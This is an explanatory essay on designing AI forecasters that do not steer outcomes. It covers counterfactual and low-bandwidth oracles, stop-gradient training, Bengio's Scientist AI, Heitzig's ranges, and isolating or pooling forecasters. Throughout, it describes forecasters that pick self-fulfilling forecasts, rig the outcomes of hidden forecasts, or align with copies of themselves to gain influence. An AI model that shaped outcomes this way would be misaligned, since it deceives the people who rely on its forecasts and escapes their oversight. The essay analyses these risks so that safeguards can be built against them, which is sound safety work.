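Hiding 1% of answers would leave ten managers without a forecast over 1,000 releases like this one, and about five more releases would ship late. It would also slow learning. At *FutureWorld*'s rate of 2,000 forecasts a day, the company would score only 20 a day, so it would need 500 days to collect the 10,000 scored questions that Mantic used to train its first model. Hiding 10% would cut this to 50 days, but would cause about 50 extra late releases per 1,000.

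Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company earned between 0 and 25. Publishing the prediction changed the profit to 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the trained network predicts 6, and the company earns 7.8 if that prediction is published. A published prediction of 10.5 would have been accurate, but training did not reward the network for finding it.

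If the draw hides an answer and the manager then asks a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's reward again comes from a world in which someone read a forecast. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, expect managers to do this often, perhaps by rephrasing the question, because they want to know the answer. The automated system also needs an outcome to score, so a hospital that asks whether a treatment will work has to give the treatment even when it never sees the forecast.

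*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are hidden only inside the oracle's model of the world. The operator can then read every answer, but has to trust that the model is right about a situation that never occurs. Neither version stops an agent with access to the code from raising its score by rigging the outcome of a hidden forecast.

### Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers

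Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts what the answers can be. The operator writes a list of possible answers, checks that none are dangerous and has the oracle pick one. The operator then acts on the answer, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle based on it. For example, the oracle might choose from a list of companies and get a larger reward the better its choice performs on the stock market that week.

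An oracle that can only answer "yes" or "no" can't write a persuasive message, but it can still cause a bank run. In the bank-run example, announcing "no", or 0%, leaves an 8.1% chance of a run, so "no" would be right 91.9% of the time. Announcing "yes", or 100%, raises the chance of a run to 94.6%, so "yes" would be right more often. An oracle rewarded for being right would therefore answer "yes".

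Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer is the same whether or not people hear it. A question about whether a hurricane will reach Florida passes this test. The bank question does not pass if "no" would be the better answer when nobody hears it.

Limiting the oracle to a short list of forecasts reduces its accuracy very little. If it can announce only 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, rounding adds at most 0.016 to its expected Brier loss. The lack of an explanation is a bigger drawback, since a manager who reads "75%" doesn't learn which part of the release is in trouble.

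Short answers that are safe separately can be dangerous when combined. Suppose an operator trusts any five-bit message, which allows 32 answers, but has a question with 1,024 possible answers. Two oracles could each supply five of the ten bits needed, but the full answer might still be harmful. Armstrong and O'Rourke would let the operator combine answers this way only if it can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

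### Training that ignores the forecast's effects

Developers do not need to hide forecasts if they train on questions that resolved before the model saw them. If they also want fresh data, they might keep only the forecasts that nobody acted on, but this is safe only if a forecast has no effect on whether it is kept. Suppose the company penalises the AI by its Brier loss only when the manager does not add staff. The AI can then avoid every penalty by always announcing more than 50%, so that the manager always adds staff. The random draw in the counterfactual oracle prevents this, because no answer can change the odds of being scored.

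Another approach is to publish every forecast but not reward the forecaster for its effects. Training on the Brier loss pushes a forecast towards the truth, but it also includes the term that rewards influence, *s*(1 − 2*p*), where *s* is the slope of people's reaction, *f*(*p*). A stop-gradient tells the training code to treat a quantity as fixed when calculating how to adjust the model. Applying it to *f*(*p*) removes the influence term, so training pushes the forecast towards whatever is true at that moment.

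In the bank-run example, the influence term is 0.32 at a forecast of 10%, so ordinary training would keep lowering the forecast even though 10% is accurate. Training with a stop-gradient would leave the forecast at 10%.

Developers need a stop-gradient when the training calculation simulates how readers will react. If they train on real outcomes with ordinary supervised learning, the calculation already leaves out the influence term because it has no formula for the depositors' behaviour. Neither method protects against influence-seeking if developers then choose between models by their live scores.

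The method also doesn't ensure that the AI settles at a good fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an AI that tries to make its forecast match its beliefs, which change with each forecast it considers. It can settle only at a fixed point, and which one depends on where it starts and how it searches. They think such an AI is probably safer than one that maximises its score, but in the bank-run example it could still settle on a forecast near 90%.

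### What clean training data leave open

Hudson and Treutlein's main objection is that historical data don't determine how an oracle will behave once people read its forecasts. An oracle could learn to predict what would happen if it gave no forecast, to predict what will happen after it gives one, or to pick whichever forecast will score best. On resolved questions, all three produce the same answers and the same training loss, so the loss can't be used to distinguish them. Their answers differ only in use, when an oracle that had learned the first would tell the manager "70%" and one that had learned the third would say "50%".

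Hudson and Treutlein want an oracle that ignores its forecasts' effects when choosing among them, but they write that nobody knows how to make training more likely to produce one. Training a counterfactual oracle does somewhat better on this point than training on historical data. Its training questions come from a setting where people usually read the forecasts, so an oracle that habitually predicted the effects of publication would score lower.

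In Abram Demski's 2019 story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", the people who build a prediction machine take comfort in having trained it only for accuracy. One argument in the story compares the machine's inner parts to traders in a prediction market. Training gives more weight to parts whose predictions come true, so it will favor a part that can make its own predictions come true. This is the same problem as in assassination markets, but it occurs inside a single model and requires no overall plan to manipulate anyone.

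Demski's argument is strongest for a system that keeps learning from outcomes its forecasts have affected. If the model is trained only on a fixed set of questions whose outcomes are already known, no part of it can gain weight by making its own predictions come true. Hudson and Treutlein's objection still applies, because a part that gained weight for other reasons might behave differently once people respond to its forecasts.

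An AI forecaster can still make self-fulfilling forecasts even if developers keep it from modelling itself. Suppose the newspaper's AI has no model of itself, but its model of the world includes a rival forecaster that is nearly always right and that depositors follow. To predict a run, the AI has to predict what the rival will announce. It will reject any scenario in which the rival is wrong, which leaves announcements of 10%, 60% or 90%. The AI then reports one of those numbers itself.

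Asking the same question repeatedly can have a similar effect. If yesterday's forecast appears in today's news, the AI will take the depositors' reaction to it into account, even if it doesn't recognise the forecast as its own. Its daily forecasts will then move gradually towards a fixed point. Neither result is certain, because both depend on how the AI makes its forecasts and what it reads.

Counterfactual oracles have the same weakness when there are two. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask one about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its own forecast but people did read the other's. Each then adjusts its forecast to the other's, and they can agree only at a fixed point.

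Asking a forecaster what would happen if nobody used AI forecasts can backfire. So many people now use AI that this premise is very unlikely, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns about the risk of unlikely premises. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that a manipulative AI already exists and could fake the evidence for any premise. If the premise has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true for ordinary reasons, manipulation is about ten times as likely to explain evidence for it, so the forecaster would describe a world run by the manipulative AI.

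### Bengio's Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for a forecaster with no interest in outcomes is the Scientist AI, from a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at the nonprofit LawZero. It would infer explanations for a fixed body of data and use them to estimate probabilities. The version in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) has no memory from one question to the next and no training signal from the outside world. It deals with influence much as a counterfactual oracle does, by letting users ask what would happen if someone deleted the answer immediately. A second copy can then judge whether revealing the answer would cause harm.

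The 2025 version also requires each question to have only one valid answer. If a question's premise is impossible, any probability is consistent with the data, and a hidden goal could influence which one the system gives. The proposed safeguard is to reject questions whose premises are impossible or extremely unlikely.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe a dilemma with published forecasts. A forecaster that ignores its own influence will make systematic errors, while one that takes it into account may start choosing forecasts for their effects. Fornasiere and colleagues propose that during training, the system only estimate how likely an event would be if the system announced a particular number, and do this for many different numbers. This way, it never has to decide what to announce during training. They acknowledge that making these estimates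 accurate is an open problem.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) assigns the remaining choice to a separate program called the Scaffold. In the bank-run example, the Scaffold would query the Predictor for the probability of a run if the newspaper published 1%, 2% and so on. The Predictor's answer would match the published figure at 10%, 60% and 90%. The Scaffold would then choose among these three forecasts by a written rule that people can audit, such as taking the one with the lowest predicted harm.

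A guardrail then compares publishing the chosen forecast with publishing nothing. Suppose the chance of a run is 20% with no forecast, and the operator withholds any forecast that would raise the log-odds of a run by 0.5 or more. The guardrail would allow a forecast of 10%, which would lower the risk, but block one of 90%, which would raise the log-odds by about 3.6. The newspaper still influences its readers, but its editors can see and change the rule that determines how.

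Under the training rules, developers may not use the results of published forecasts to adjust the current model or to choose between versions of it. They may add those results to the data for a later model, as ordinary observations. They also may not choose which future models to keep based on success in use, a rule that would be hard to follow for a company whose customers buy the forecaster with the best record.

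Bengio and colleagues suggest a stop-gradient as one way to follow these rules. The model's explanations of past data would feed into its forecasts, but errors in forecasts about the future could not change the explanations. They have not yet shown that this method satisfies their formal definition of training that ignores consequences.

In one of their examples, a counter moves one step left or right at a time, and the chance of a step to the right equals the announced forecast, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is therefore accurate, so a forecaster could steer the counter almost anywhere without losing accuracy. That definition requires any pull at +5 to have an equal and opposite pull at −5. A forecaster that meets this requirement can't steer the counter to +10 from both sides of zero, but it could still steer the counter to zero.

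Bengio and colleagues' main theorem sets an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that both numbers are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training does not reward them. In one illustration, harming 100 users of a mental-health chatbot takes 100 errors per user. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000.

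Neither number can be calculated directly for a real system, and the theorem assumes that training doesn't greatly increase the share of dangerous models. The theorem also offers little protection against harms a forecaster can cause with one wrong answer, such as raising a false alarm about a bank or leading a manager to postpone a release. For these cases, an operator has to rely on the training rules, the Scaffold and the guardrail.

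No one has built the full system. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the data, such as separating a fact from someone's claim about it in each record, but they don't provide a finished method for producing such data. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio acknowledged the demand for agents with goals. In the short term, he would use a forecaster without goals to improve the monitors that companies already place around such agents.

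### Reporting a range

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that a counterfactual answer, which predicts what would happen if no one read it, stops describing the actual world once someone does. An oracle could instead look for answers that come true even when people read them, but it would usually find several, and a capable system might learn to exploit the choice among them. Heitzig proposes removing that choice by having the oracle report a range determined by a fixed rule.

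For a simple probability, the rule starts from the chance of the event if the oracle gave no answer. In the bank-run example, suppose that chance is 20%. If depositors heard 20%, the chance of a run would fall to 15.8%. If they heard 15.8%, it would fall to about 13%, and so on down to 10%. The oracle therefore reports "10% to 20%". The true chance will stay within that range if depositors never react more strongly to a range than to the individual numbers in it.

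The next table shows the methods applied to the same bank, first when the chance of a run without a forecast is 20%, and then when depositors are already nervous and that chance is 70%.

| Method | Announced chance and true chance afterwards, from 20% | The same, from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the accuracy of published forecasts | 100%, then 94.6% | 100%, then 94.6% |
| Counterfactual oracle | 20%, then 15.8% | 70%, then 71.8% |
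| Stop-gradient training that starts from the chance without a forecast | 10%, then 10% | 90%, then 90% |
| Scaffold that picks the least harmful accurate forecast | 10%, then 10% | 10%, then 10% |
| Heitzig's range | 10% to 20%, then within the range | 70% to 90%, then within the range |

Only the Scaffold prevents a probable run when depositors are nervous, because someone specified that runs are bad. The other methods that remove the forecaster's interest in the outcome don't favor the good outcome. Ranges can also be too wide to be useful. Heitzig describes a startup for which forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true. A version of the rule that includes every such value reports "10% to 90%".

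### Separating the forecaster from the means to act

A careful training method is little help if the finished forecaster also trades or merges code. The company can have one program make forecasts, without a trading account, email or commit rights, and another trade on those forecasts under written rules. It must also keep their rewards separate. If the company trained both programs on trading profits, the forecaster would learn to announce whichever forecasts made money, including ones that changed the outcome. The trading program's profits still depend on the release, so the company should apply the break-even test to that program as it would to any other trader.

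The forecaster also needs data it can read but not change. The company could copy the code every night to an isolated computer, where the forecaster can run any test without affecting the release. The copy will sometimes be out of date. Suppose one release in ten gets a serious bug on the last day, which raises its chance of delay from 20% to 80%. A forecaster that can't see the bug has to announce 26% for every release, and its expected Brier loss rises from 0.16 to 0.19. This is a small increase compared with the 0.16 an agent could gain by controlling the outcome.

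Web access is harder to make read-only, because every request reaches someone else's server and some requests submit forms or trigger other actions. A forecaster that searches stored copies of pages sends no requests to those servers, but it will miss anything published since the pages were last copied.

### Delaying and pooling forecasts

The company can also limit who has time to react to the forecast. If it seals the forecast until the code is final on Thursday night, engineers can't give up on the release because of it, but the marketing team can still postpone Friday's launch event. The drawback is that the manager can't use the forecast to decide whether to add staff. The company could show it early to the manager alone, but then the forecaster might still pick a number to influence the manager.

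Pooling forecasts reduces each forecaster's influence, as a prediction market with many small traders does. Suppose the true chance of a delay moves by five points for every ten-point change in the published figure. If the company publishes the average of 20 forecasts and rewards each forecaster separately, the largest error that could benefit a forecaster under the Brier rule falls from 25 points to 1.25. But if only one forecaster notices a bug, the average may hide its warning.

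This protection disappears if the 20 forecasters are copies of one model and the developer rewards their combined score. That score would again be highest if they misreported by up to 25 points. Pooling different questions has the same weakness. If one forecaster answers for 20 releases and the company publishes only the average, the forecaster has less influence on each release but gains from its influence on all 20.

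Related accounts should therefore share no memory or private channel, and no account's reward should depend on another's results. Copies of the same model could still reach the same conclusion independently, which is a reason to mix models from different developers despite the extra cost.

Copies also complicate the random draw in a counterfactual oracle. If two copies answer the same question and the company hides each answer with a separate 1% chance, both will be hidden only about once in 10,000 questions. In nearly every case where one copy's hidden answer is scored, people will have read the other copy's forecast. The company should instead make one draw per question and use it to hide or show all the copies' answers. It can't hide another company's forecasts, so this works best for questions that nobody outside the company is forecasting.

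### When someone acts on an honest forecast

Even a forecaster that gains nothing from influence will change what people do. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports experiments in which predictions about people's behaviour influenced their later choices, whether the prediction came from a virtual agent, a language-model assistant or something labelled only "AI". Predictions from a human expert had a stronger effect, so replacing the AI with a person would not solve the problem.

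Accurate forecasts from an AI with no hidden aim can also help someone cause harm. A trader who holds "late" contracts could ask how likely a delay would be if a certain test failed, or if a certain engineer were away, to find the easiest way to cause one. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees don't cover such misuse, and they note that a system built around their Predictor may act as an agent even if the Predictor doesn't.

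When a question looks like planning for sabotage, the company would do better to record who asked it than to have a guardrail refuse it, because a release manager has good reasons to ask the same thing. The company should also check whether the person or agent who asked holds contracts on the release and has the access needed to act on the answer.
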